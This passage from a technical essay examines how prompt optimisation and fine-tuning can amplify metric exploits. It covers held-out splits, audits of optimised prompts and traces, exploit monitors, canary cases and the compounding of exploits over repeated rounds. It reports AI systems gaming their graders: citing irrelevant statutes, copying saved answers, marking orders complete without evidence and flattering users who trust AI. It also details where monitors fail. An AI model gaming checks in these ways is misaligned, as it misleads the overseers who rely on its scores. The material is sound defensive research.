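At a 60% pass rate, this produces 420 traces, twice as many as the simple split, and each search is as large as before. However, it requires a second prompt search, and the two searches may lead to different styles, so the tuned model would learn a mixture of them.

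The trace runs also provide a free check on the search. The search on half A didn't use half B, so the winning prompt's pass rate on half B contains no selection noise. If the engineers run the seed prompt on the same clauses, they get a fair estimate of the gain before they pay for any fine-tuning, with a standard error of about 2.4 points for one half. If they use the result to pick the better of the two prompts, they shouldn't quote the same figure as that prompt's gain, because that would bring the selection noise back.

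Nobody seems to have tested cross-fitting on an optimised prompt's traces, and its benefit depends on the optimiser. It would help most with prompts that contain long lists of training answers and very little with prompts that contain three demonstrations. It can't keep metric exploits out of the training data. If the judge rewards citing irrelevant statutes, both searches may produce prompts that exploit this, and both halves of the data will then be full of irrelevant citations.

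BetterTogether runs a second prompt search on the tuned model. After cross-fitting, that model has trained on traces from all 700 clauses, so a clean search would need another 350 that no earlier stage had used.

### New inputs and independent evaluators

Separate sets, Thresholdout and the Ladder all protect the estimate of the metric's average on new cases. If the metric is wrong, they give an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity. Engineers therefore have to change both the inputs and the evaluator when they check a gain.

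| | Old metric | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| **Old inputs** | Detects no false gain, because this is the score that the search maximised | Detects metric exploits, but not memorised answers or a lucky choice of cases |
| **New inputs** | Detects selection noise and memorised examples, but not metric exploits | Detects all three, but doesn't show which one caused the loss |

Scoring new inputs with the same judge can't reveal an exploit of that judge, but comparing scores across inputs and graders separates the sources of a gain. Suppose the optimised prompt raises the judge's pass rate by 20 points on the selection set and 14 points on new clauses, while lawyers who grade the same new explanations find a gain of only 5. Luck and memorised examples then account for 6 of the 20 points, the judge's errors account for 9, and the remaining 5 are real. This subtraction works only if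 the judge and the lawyers use the same scale because, as Wahi points out, changing the units of either measure changes the gap between them.

Lumer and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of task set and judge. With the original judges, the gain on new tasks was less than half the gain on the selection tasks. They also rescored 12 of the new tasks with a judge from another company, which gave some evidence that the gain did not come from exploiting the original judges.

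One author also checked a sample of citations from the new tasks without knowing the judges' verdicts. The original judge of factual support agreed with the author on 80% of 45 citations, and seven of its nine errors were too generous. The original judge of relevance agreed on 78%, and all ten of its errors were too strict. The outside judge agreed on 80% for factual support and 91% for relevance. A judge that is equally too generous to both prompts can still measure the gain correctly, so finding an exploit would require labelling citations from each prompt separately and checking whether the judge had become more generous to the optimised one.

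The cell with old inputs and an independent evaluator is the easiest to overlook, but filling it takes little extra work because the outputs already exist. In Wahi's contract incident, the judge's pass rate rose by 57 points while the precision of defect detection stayed the same. A lawyer comparing 20 explanations from before and after the search could probably have noticed an exploit of that size. Detecting smaller exploits requires larger samples, for the same reasons that detecting small gains does.

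An independent evaluator is useful only if its errors differ from the metric's. A second language model may also give higher scores to explanations that cite statutes, even if another company trained it.

### Frozen splits in practice

Wahi's field report describes a production system that kept the same split of its test cases for the whole run. The software first ran every case with the original prompt, then divided the cases into training and held-out sets with the same proportion of passes and failures. The models that diagnosed failures and wrote new prompts received only training cases. After each change, the software recorded the held-out pass rate but not which cases had failed. It used only the training pass rate to decide whether to keep the change.

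On the largest suite, which has 100 contract-editing cases, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence and calls this the only result in the report that supports a claim of generalisation.

The held-out gain of 10.5 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a net gain of only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite often moved the result by one case. Even if only two cases changed, a prompt with no real effect would improve both a quarter of the time. The close match between 11.1 and 10.5 is also partly luck, since one case more or less would have made the held-out gain 15.8 or 5.3 points.

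A language model also judged the edits in this suite against a written requirement for each case, so the 19 cases were new inputs scored with the old metric. They provide some evidence against memorised examples but none against an exploit of the judge.

The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case was worth 12 to 25 points. Wahi's software warned of overfitting whenever the training pass rate rose and the held-out rate didn't. On sets this small, the warning would often be false. Suppose a new prompt fixes 10% of all cases and breaks none. The chance that it fixes none of the held-out cases is 66% with four cases, 43% with eight and still 14% with 19. Wahi uses these small sets to detect severe failures, not to measure performance. For suites with fewer than 20 cases, the system uses no held-out set and relies on mechanical checks and a model that reviews each proposed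 change.

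## Auditing the prompt and the traces before training

A prompt search produces instructions that people can read. Once engineers replace those instructions with a plain prompt and fine-tune the model, any strategy they contained survives only in the weights, where nobody can read it. An audit should therefore start with the optimised prompt, then examine the traces it produced.

### Exploits in plain English

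In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll looked for exploits in GEPA's prompts and in the written reasoning of models after reinforcement learning. They used the three flawed rewards described earlier, which favoured following wrong hints, hiding flaws in word chains, and agreeing with users who trusted AI advice. They compared systems that hacked the rewards at similar rates.

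In all three settings, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. The exploit appeared less consistently in the trained models' reasoning. In the task about false ideas, their reasoning only sometimes included doubts about the user's idea, and very rarely referred to treating trusting users differently. With GEPA, the rule was clear in both the prompt and the model's reasoning.

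GEPA changes a model's behaviour only by changing the wording of its prompt, so its strategies have to appear there in some form. But the comparison with reasoning traces favours prompts, because the researchers chose tasks where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first. Exploits in programming tasks usually take some planning, so a model's reasoning would probably reveal more of them.

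### Removing the exploit from the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploit from each prompt and keep everything else. They call this sanitisation. The metric's score generally fell, while true performance rose and the model hacked less often, so the prompts had evidently contained useful advice as well as the exploit. In one example, they removed the rules for telling sceptics from believers and the instructions to confirm believers' ideas. They kept the advice to explain that there was no scientific evidence and to make professional recommendations.

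In a few cases, the deletion left remnants that still caused some hacking, though less than before:

- Some prompts still contained examples of the behaviour.
- One prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". When a hint looked like a grading script, the model copied the answer from it more often.
- Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

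The contract reviewer could have the same problem. Deleting the instruction to cite a statute may not be enough if every demonstration in the prompt cites one. The engineers should run the cleaned prompt on some clauses and count the citations.

Deleting a bad instruction is also safer than adding a contrary one. In Wahi's field report, one section of a prompt began with an instruction to read a reference file, and the agent timed out on four cases where it had no file access. Adding an instruction not to use file tools fixed two of them. The other two worked only after the new instruction was placed above the old one, with explicit wording that it took priority.

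Long prompts are harder to check, so Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic way to cut text that doesn't contribute to the reward. Cutting this text helps reveal the exploit, but text that doesn't raise the score can still affect the traces, as a memorised answer key might. Someone should therefore read the full version of the prompt that will generate the training data.

The sanitisation experiments measured how a model behaved when given the cleaned prompt. They support the first half of the chain, but they don't show what a model would learn from training on traces generated with that prompt.

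### Why reading the prompt isn't enough

Singhal and colleagues warn that hacked prompts can seem reasonable while changing the output in ways nobody requested. A demand for exactly 65 sentences is a good example. Reviewers can tell whether the wording of a change is sensible by reading it, but they have to look at the outputs to find out what the change does.

The finished prompt also shows little about why the optimiser added each rule. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) criticises GEPA's search process as a black box. In one test on school maths problems, GEPA started from a defective prompt and lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. The paper proposes an alternative, VISTA, in which language models suggest labelled explanations for a failure and then rewrite the prompt. VISTA reached 87.6% from the same prompt and left a record of its reasons. Such a record could help the lawyers tell whether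 a 24-month limit came from company policy or from three failing contracts.

Engineers can also compare prompts from separate searches. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* includes all three prompts that GEPA produced independently for one small model, so readers can compare their rules. If three searches for the contract reviewer all produced a rule about citing statutes, the judge would probably be the cause, whereas a rule from only one search could be there by chance.

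Finding an exploit in the prompt is also a reason to repair the metric. For the word chains, Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing the model's commentary before the judge reads the answer, so that the commentary can't influence the score.

### A procedure for the traces

For the contract reviewer, an audit of the traces could work like this:

1. Run the seed prompt and the optimised prompt on the same clauses, and save every trace, including the failures.
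2. Compare the two sets for length, number of citations, opening sentences, and phrases that are common in one set but rare in the other.
3. Rescore both sets with an independent evaluator that doesn't know which prompt produced which trace.
4. Have lawyers read a random sample of the traces that passed the filter.
5. Have them read a second sample, made up of the traces whose scores rose most compared with the seed prompt's traces for the same clauses.
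6. In both samples, read the reasoning and the first module's output as well as the final explanation.
7. Remove any suspicious feature from some of the explanations, and have the original judge score them again.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure on an optimised prompt's traces, but some evidence supports individual steps. In Wahi's contract incident, step 2 would have revealed the preamble immediately. Comparing runs also helps language models find exploits. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites TRACE, a benchmark of exploits in code, on which the best model's result rose from 45% to 63% when it could compare runs.

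For step 3, whether the evaluator gives its reasons before or after its score may matter more than the wording of its scoring guide. Wahi's team spent four rounds rewriting the guide for a judge of code quality, and its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Then they made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9%. They tested only one judge on 54 code directories, but the change takes almost no effort to try.

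Step 7 adapts a method that Kezendirane used to label exploits. Software replayed each run, undid the suspected manipulation in the final result and recalculated the score. If the score fell, the manipulation had worked. Suppose an explanation scores 0.72 with a statute citation and 0.60 without it, and the pass threshold is 0.66. The explanation passed only because of the citation, and a lawyer can then decide whether the citation was relevant.

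### How many traces to read

A clean random sample is less reassuring than it looks. If a share *p* of the traces contain exploits, the chance of finding none in *n* random traces is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a random sample of 100 traces contains no exploits, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of exploits is 3.0%, so a training set of 1,200 traces could still contain about 36. For *n* clean traces, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. Ruling out a share of 1% or more at the same confidence level takes 299 clean traces.

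Even a small share of hacked traces can matter, as it did in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data, where about 1.2% of traces contained hacks. A random sample of 100 traces from such a set would have a 30% chance of containing no hacks. Auditors would need to read about 250 to have a 95% chance of including at least one hacked trace.

These figures assume that readers recognise every exploit. If they notice only 60% and find none in a sample of 100 traces, exploits could still be present in up to about 5% of all traces, instead of 3%.

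The second sample is a much more efficient way to find exploits. In the earlier example with 1,000 clauses, the optimised prompt produced 750 passing traces, of which 230 were exploits. Twenty random passing traces would contain about six exploits. Twenty traces from the 230 clauses that passed only with the optimised prompt would contain about 18, if the other clauses passed in the same way as before.

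Targeted samples can't be used alone to estimate the exploit share, because they overrepresent the worst traces. The lawyers can correct for this by weighting each group by its size. If they found exploits in 18 of 20 newly passing traces and 2 of 50 others, the estimate would be

$$\frac{230 \times 0.90 + 520 \times 0.04}{750} \approx 30\%$$

The random sample is still necessary because an exploit can also appear in traces that would have passed without it, and in those traces it may hardly change the score.

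### Detecting exploits automatically

Reading 300 traces takes a lawyer a long time, so engineers will want a language model to do some of the reading. That model has to distinguish exploits from honest mistakes that happen to score well.

Kezendirane tested this with an agent that matched orders to delivery records. Its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, so it could cheat by dropping orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. It tried to cheat in 14 of 60 runs and failed honestly in 35. In 29 of those 35, the score was higher than the agent's real progress.

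Each monitor received a log of the run with notes on what each action had changed. One version of the monitor's instructions listed the two known exploits, and the other defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Instructions | Exploit attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | List of exploits | 13 | 20 |
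| Llama 3.1 8B | General definition | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | List of exploits | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | General definition | 9 | 1 |
| Two rules written in code | – | 14 | 1 |

Changing the smaller model's instructions mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms. Gemini was better at telling exploits from non-exploits, but with only 14 exploits, the size of its advantage is uncertain. The simple rules did best because they covered exactly the two known exploits.

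The monitors had more trouble with an exploit that nobody had described to them. In some scripted runs, the agent added orders that weren't part of the task and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed. Gemini usually described this correctly but didn't flag it in any of the first 5 runs or the 25 that followed, even with the general definition. Given the plain log, the Llama model flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened.

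An explanation that points to specific evidence is easier to check. In HackBench, a test from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), every command in a run has a number, and the monitor must list the commands that make up the exploit. A monitor for the contract reviewer could quote the sentence that led to an undeserved score, and a lawyer could check the quotation quickly.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it can examine. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that received only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome classified 36.4% of runs correctly, which is worse than guessing. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. According to Kezendirane, BenchShield's method reaches 96% by using records from the computers that run the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives its judges a record of the files each agent read and wrote, its calls to the evaluator, and recalculated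 scores. Such records matter most for agents that can open files or run code. An irrelevant statute, by contrast, is visible in the explanation, but recognising that it is irrelevant takes legal knowledge.

Two other methods look for signs of exploitation that a reader might miss. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) found that models with a shortcut available settled on their final answer earlier in their reasoning, and with less uncertainty, than models working honestly. This pattern could help auditors choose which traces to read, although an easy clause might also produce it. *IR$^3$* (2026) splits a learned reward into a legitimate part and a part that comes from exploits. It then generates several answers and keeps the one that scores best after a penalty for the exploit part. A trace filter could use the same score, but only if the split were accurate.

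Repeated use can weaken any of these monitors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked when a model trained against it. They also found that monitors with random errors did better than monitors with errors a model could learn to exploit.

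### Mechanical checks and canary cases

Wahi's system checks each proposed change to a prompt with ordinary software before a language model reviews it. If the software rejects the change, the model can't overrule it. Over about 50 rounds of changes in ten test suites, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals.

| Check | Rule for the prompt | Logged | Possible use on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example cap | Add at most one example per round | 2 | None, since training needs many examples |
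| Edit cap | Edit at most two instructions, or five in a major restructuring | 0 | None |
| Tool leak | Don't add instructions to read files, search or run commands | 3 | Search for file access and mentions of the judge or a hidden reference |
| Format | The prompt must still work with the software and request the same kind of output | 1 | Reject traces with missing fields or scores |
| Rerun | Undo the change if the training pass rate falls | 6 | None before training, but engineers can test the tuned model |
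| Canary | Investigate if the system passes an impossible case | 1 | Add canaries to the clauses, then remove them before training |

The example cap exists because copying a case into the prompt is the easiest way to memorise it. Wahi also requires every new example to use placeholders for names and dates, avoid quoting real cases, and state a general principle with a right and a wrong way to apply it. Even with the cap, a prompt can accumulate many examples over many rounds.

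The 13 events are weaker evidence for the mechanical checks than they appear. Both example-cap rejections happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the software allowed only one. The format entry is the placeholder prompt described earlier, which a person caught. All six changes that lowered the pass rate had already passed the mechanical checks and the reviewing model, and the software found them only by running the cases again.

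Canary cases originated in a mistake in a suite of 47 contract cases, where one reference answer treated the full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No honest reviewer would give that answer, but some agents passed all 47 cases by copying saved answers, the exploit described earlier. Without access to the saved files, the same system passed 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a warning that the agent may have cheated.

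Canaries should work well on training data if the risk is a leaked answer. The engineers could add a few clauses with absurd reference notes to the 2,000 they use to generate traces. If an explanation matched one of those notes, they would know to look for a leak or a fault in the judge. A match wouldn't prove cheating, since an ambiguous case or a software error could also cause one. Canaries probably wouldn't reveal that the reviewer was citing irrelevant statutes, because that exploit doesn't depend on knowing the reference.

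A check for copied text would also work on the traces. Wahi's reviewing model looks for stretches of about ten or more words copied from a training case. A simple program could compare each trace with the lawyers' notes and the optimised prompt. Text copied from the notes would suggest that the model had seen the reference, and text copied from the prompt could be a memorised answer or a stock preamble.

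### Why the traces need regenerating

Cleaning the prompt changes only future outputs. The existing traces still contain whatever the old prompt produced, so the engineers have to generate new traces or try to remove the bad ones.

Filtering removes only the exploits that are found. If a monitor worked as well on the 750 traces as Gemini did with the general definition, catching 9 in 14 exploits and wrongly flagging 1 in 35 honest traces, it would remove about 148 of the 230 exploits and 15 of the 520 sound explanations. That would leave 587 traces, 14% of them exploits. If a cleaned prompt produced the same 520 sound explanations and only the seed prompt's 20 exploits, 3.7% of the resulting 540 traces would be exploits.

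Regenerating the data takes far more compute than reading the prompt. In one of Wahi's 100-case runs, the models that diagnosed failures and wrote and reviewed changes processed about 15,000 tokens, or pieces of text, while running the cases took about 45 million. It therefore makes sense to audit the prompt first and test the cleaned version on a few dozen clauses before generating the full set.

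The engineers should repeat the audit on the new traces, because remnants in the prompt can still cause exploits. They should also repair the filter. If the judge still rewards irrelevant statutes, the filter will keep any explanation that cites one, even when the prompt no longer asks for such citations.

### Blind spots and unwanted reasoning

An independent evaluator may share the original judge's weaknesses. In one of Wahi's code reviews, a program never released the memory it used, yet a judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while an expert gave it 1. In another, the judge noticed that the code silently discarded every error but praised this as defensive. Wahi's companion paper warns that a whole panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good.

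Engineers can test whether evaluators share a blind spot by adding irrelevant statutes to sound explanations and having each evaluator score both versions. If an evaluator scores the altered versions higher, it isn't an independent check for this flaw.

Good final answers can also hide a problem in the reasoning, which may be how Azarbal and colleagues' model learned to hack from honest solutions. Auditors who checked only the answers would have approved that data. The lawyers auditing the contract reviewer's traces should look for reasoning about what the judge rewards, even in traces that reach a sound conclusion. They could discard those traces or train the model without any written reasoning, but it is unclear whether that would prevent the effect.

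*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The engineers therefore also need to test the fine-tuned model, using the plain prompt it will have in deployment and an evaluator that was not used in the audit.

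## Repeated rounds of prompt search and fine-tuning

After fine-tuning a model, engineers can search for a new prompt for it, filter a new set of traces, and fine-tune again. Each pass through prompt search and fine-tuning is one round. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such automated loops, describes them as self-reinforcing because each round builds on the results of earlier ones. If those results include metric exploits, the exploit share may compound from round to round, because each model starts from the last one's filtered outputs.

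No known study has counted exploits over several rounds of prompt search and fine-tuning. The argument that exploits compound is based on a simple calculation and on experiments with related kinds of repeated training.

### The odds of an exploit

Suppose a share *p* of the contract reviewer's explanations use an exploit, such as citing an irrelevant statute. The filter passes a share *a* of these and a share *b* of the honest ones. Among the kept traces, the ratio of exploits to sound explanations is then *pa* to (1 − *p*)*b*. If the fine-tuned model reproduces this mixture, its own exploit share *p*′ satisfies

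$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of an exploit are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each round multiplies them by *a*/*b*. The share of exploits therefore grows whenever exploits pass more often than honest attempts.

For example, suppose exploits pass 95% of the time, honest explanations pass 60% of the time, and the first model uses the exploit in 4% of its outputs. The odds that an output uses the exploit start at 0.042 and grow by a factor of 1.58 each round. After five rounds the odds are about ten times higher, at 0.41, which means 29% of outputs use the exploit.

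| Rounds completed | Exploit share of outputs | Judge's pass rate | Outputs that are sound and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 61% | 58% |
| 1 | 6% | 62% | 56% |
| 3 | 14% | 65% | 51% |
| 5 | 29% | 70% | 42% |
| 10 | 80% | 88% | 12% |

Engineers who tracked only the pass rate would think the reviewer was improving steadily.

This calculation includes only the filter, but a prompt search can also make the exploit more common before the filter runs. In the earlier example with 1,000 clauses, a single search multiplied the odds by about 11, slightly more than the increase from five rounds of filtering at these rates.

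### What slows or reverses the growth

In practice, the pass rates will change and training won't reproduce the mixture exactly. The table shows how different changes would affect the 29% figure.

| Change | Exploit share after five rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| The pass rate of honest explanations rises from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% | 10% |
| From the second round on, half of the training traces come from the original model | 10% |
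| Half of every training set consists of explanations written by lawyers | 1% |
| After two rounds, engineers repair the judge so that only 30% of exploits pass | 1% |
| Training changes the odds by only 1.26 times each round, half as much on a logarithmic scale | 12% |

As honest explanations improve, the share of exploits grows more slowly because the exploit loses its advantage, but the share won't fall unless honest explanations pass more often than exploits. Adding traces from the original model also only slows the growth, because those traces went through the same flawed filter and contain some exploits too. In this example, the share would level off at about 12%.

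Explanations written by lawyers work better because they contain no exploits. If they make up a share λ of the training data, a small exploit share is multiplied by about (1 − λ)*a*/*b* each round. With the pass rates above, the exploit dies out when λ is more than 37%, because this factor is then below 1.

Imperfect learning could also speed up the growth, if the model picks up a stock citation more fully than the skill of legal analysis.

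Theoretical work on models that train on their own outputs supports parts of this account. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), a loop that repeatedly retrains a model on selected outputs converges, but the outputs lose their variety. Adding real data in each round makes the loop more stable. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that retraining without selection is stable if the initial model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough.

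In these proofs, the selection usually reflects what people want. If the judge is flawed, the same mathematics implies that training would favour whatever the judge prefers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) identifies this weakness when selections correlate negatively with users' preferences.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting rewards to preserve variety. This could also limit exploits. If one judge multiplied the odds of an exploit by 1.58 and the next by 0.5, two rounds would multiply them by 0.79, and the exploit would slowly disappear. Alternating would not give this protection if both judges rewarded irrelevant statutes.

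### Repeated passes in BetterTogether

Soylu and colleagues tested the full BetterTogether sequence, which includes a second prompt search. They also tested two passes of fine-tuning with the plain prompt and no prompt search. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Model | One search | Search, fine-tuning, search | One fine-tuning | Two fine-tunings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
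| Wikipedia questions | Mistral 7B | 33.8 | 37.6 | 22.9 | 24.0 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 33.3 | 34.8 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 46.7 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| School maths | Mistral 7B | 46.4 | 46.8 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 26.0 | 26.3 | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 77.9 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 44.1 |
| Iris species | Mistral 7B | 57.3 | 52.7 | 29.3 | 38.0 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 65.3 | – | – |
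| | Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 79.3 | 37.3 | 39.3 |

In five of the nine pairings, the full sequence scored within one point of a single prompt search. The second search was most useful on the iris task, where it recovered most or all of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. On the maths problems, the second search lowered accuracy slightly for all three models.

The second fine-tuning pass usually made a small difference too, except for Llama 3 8B on school maths, where accuracy fell from 75.1% to 44.1%. The three runs scored 52.2%, 36.6% and 43.4%, all far below the untrained model's 72.7%, so one bad run can't explain the drop. Soylu and colleagues don't give a cause. The metric takes the last number on the first line of the answer, so a change in layout could have lowered the score without a loss of mathematical skill. But the same metric had filtered the training data, which should have discouraged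 such a change.

These results show gains and instability, but they don't show exploits. The metric compared each answer with a known correct one, and nobody looked for exploits in the traces. Two passes are also too few to reveal slow compounding, since at the rates in the odds model the exploit share would have risen only from 4% to 9%.

### Alternating in short phases

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a loop much closer to the one in the odds model. It alternated fine-tuning with a search over the model's harness, which is the prompt plus the code that manages tools, handles errors and decides when to stop. During fine-tuning, the model attempted each problem eight times and trained only on attempts that an automatic checker accepted. During the search, a language model read the logs and wrote new versions of the harness, and the software kept the version that scored best on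 256 problems.

Short phases of prompt search and fine-tuning worked better than one long phase of each. With a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, long phases reached 43.0% on questions that required a search engine and 15.6% on competition maths, while the best fixed schedule of short phases reached 50.1% and 28.3%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to each component adapting too closely to a version of the other that later changed. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they reported each method's best point on the test set.

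Phases that were too short caused a different problem in one maths run, where each harness search had only two rounds of proposals. The software accepted a harness version that had scored high by chance, and the model then trained with it. The run became unstable and the researchers stopped it. Over several rounds, selection noise can therefore affect the weights as well as the choice of prompt, and the next search starts from a model that has adapted to a version selected by chance.

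The checker compared final answers with known solutions, and the study didn't measure exploits. Its results support the idea that errors in one stage can carry over into the next, but give little evidence of how fast an exploit would spread.

*P^2O* (2026) describes another alternating method, which uses prompt templates only for problems where the model learns little from its ordinary attempts. This uses prompts efficiently, but if the metric had a flaw, these might also be the problems where a prompt was most likely to succeed by exploiting it.

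### E-SPL

Prompts and weights can also change together. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, introduce E-SPL, which evolves a population of system prompts during reinforcement learning. Each step works like this:

1. The software picks several prompts from the population, favouring those with high or uncertain ratings.
2. The model attempts each problem several times with each prompt.
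3. Training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for the same problem and prompt.
4. The software ranks the prompts by their rewards and updates their ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players from the results of games.
5. A fixed reference model studies the attempts made with the best prompt and edits that prompt. The edited version joins the population, and sometimes the reference model also combines parts of several prompts.

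Ratings are necessary because the weights and problems change at every step, so a score of 60% early in training isn't comparable to 60% later. Prompts in the same step share the same problems and weights, so ranking them against each other is fair.

E-SPL did better than reinforcement learning or prompt evolution alone. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it raised accuracy over reinforcement learning alone from 56.3% to 60.6% on AIME 2025, and from 38.8% to 45.1% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. On a search task with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, E-SPL scored 48.6%, compared with 44.2% for reinforcement learning alone and 34.0% for prompt evolution alone. Using a fixed model to edit the prompts also worked better than using the model being trained, whose changes made the editing less stable.

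The main experiments don't measure exploits, and Zhang, Chen and Stadie call the safety of such self-rewriting systems an open research question. E-SPL ranks prompts by their results on the training problems, without a held-out set. The ratings predicted which prompts would do better on test problems, which is some evidence against severe overfitting. However, the test used the same kind of reward as in training.

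Some of the evolved prompts contained rules that were useful but false. One presented a formula as exact for the largest whole number that always divides a certain kind of polynomial, although part of the formula gives only a lower bound. The researchers point out that people can read and correct such a rule. But the model may already have been rewarded for correct answers that relied on it, and correcting the prompt wouldn't undo the resulting changes to the model's weights.

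### Repeated training against a fixed judge

Wahi distinguishes a system that adapts to a fixed judge from one whose judge also changes in response. With a fixed judge, any flaw keeps the same advantage in every round, as in the odds model.

Reinforcement learning gives some idea of what repeated rounds might do, because it repeats generation, scoring and training many times in small steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a judge deliberately biased towards certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. The researchers tested each bias on two datasets and compared the biased score with a clean one. With the word and self-praise biases, the biased score kept rising on both datasets while the clean score levelled off or fell.

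In two of the eight combinations, the model never exploited the bias. The researchers suggest that the behaviour was too rare at the start for the model to discover it in the time available. The odds model gives a similar result, since an exploit with a starting share of 0.01% instead of 4% would take about 18 rounds to reach 29%. A prompt optimiser could remove this delay by writing the rare behaviour into an instruction before the first fine-tuning.

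*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that when a language model repeatedly judges another model's work, or its own, the judge's score can keep rising while the true quality of the outputs falls. This result comes from models that revise their outputs without any change to their weights, so it is stronger evidence about prompt search than about fine-tuning.

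A self-rewarding model, which learns from its own verdicts, adds another risk. If the contract reviewer is also its own judge, training on explanations full of statutes could make it more likely to approve of them, so *a* would rise from round to round. Training could also make it a better judge of law, and *a* would then fall. In both cases, the judge changes without receiving any new information from the lawyers.

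### Revising the judge between rounds

New information can help a lot. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated training with a reward model, a judge that learns its scores from people's choices between pairs of answers. To make true quality measurable, the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of people. The judges trained on its choices had only 70 million weights in most of the experiments. In each of four rounds, the larger model compared new answers from the latest policy (the model in training), and the researchers trained a new judge on its choices and then a policy against that judge.

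In the first round, pushing the policy far from its starting point made its true score collapse, although the judge's score stayed high. The gap between the two scores narrowed over the rounds because each new judge had been trained on the kinds of answers that the previous one had scored too highly. Training the judge on the comparisons from every round, not just the latest, worked best. The gains became smaller after three rounds, and a small gap remained after four.

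Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the last policy instead, it exploited the judge again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true score was zero or lower in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in its answers. The starting point also matters in the odds model. If exploits had reached 80% of the outputs, a repaired judge that halved the odds each round would need seven rounds to bring the share below 4%.

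For the contract reviewer, this suggests restarting from the original weights in each round and keeping all the lawyers' past judgements when revising the judge. The policy in these experiments had only 410 million parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning, so the exact figures may not apply. A restart also loses useful skills from earlier rounds unless the new training data covers them, and it doesn't help if that data comes from the old, contaminated model.

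Fixing one flaw may also just replace it with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model against a reward model and added a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty had caused the change.

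Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of audit examples can reliably distinguish a successful repair of a judge from one that has moved its bias elsewhere. The examples don't include the new outputs that the repaired judge will encourage. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend optimising against the repaired judge and checking the resulting outputs for changes in correctness and in other features, including length, confidence and sycophancy.

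Prompt search lets the engineers do this check with fairly little effort. After removing the judge's bias toward statutes, they could run a new search against the revised judge and have lawyers read the results before any fine-tuning. If the new winning prompt contained instructions to write long lists of caveats, the judge would probably need another repair. The engineers should also test the revised judge on new cases, since it can overfit its tuning examples, as Wahi's code-quality judge did.

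### Why later prompts can look cleaner

After the first round, reading the prompt becomes a less reliable way to find exploits. The optimiser keeps an instruction if it raises the score, and an instruction can't raise the score much if the model already follows it by default.

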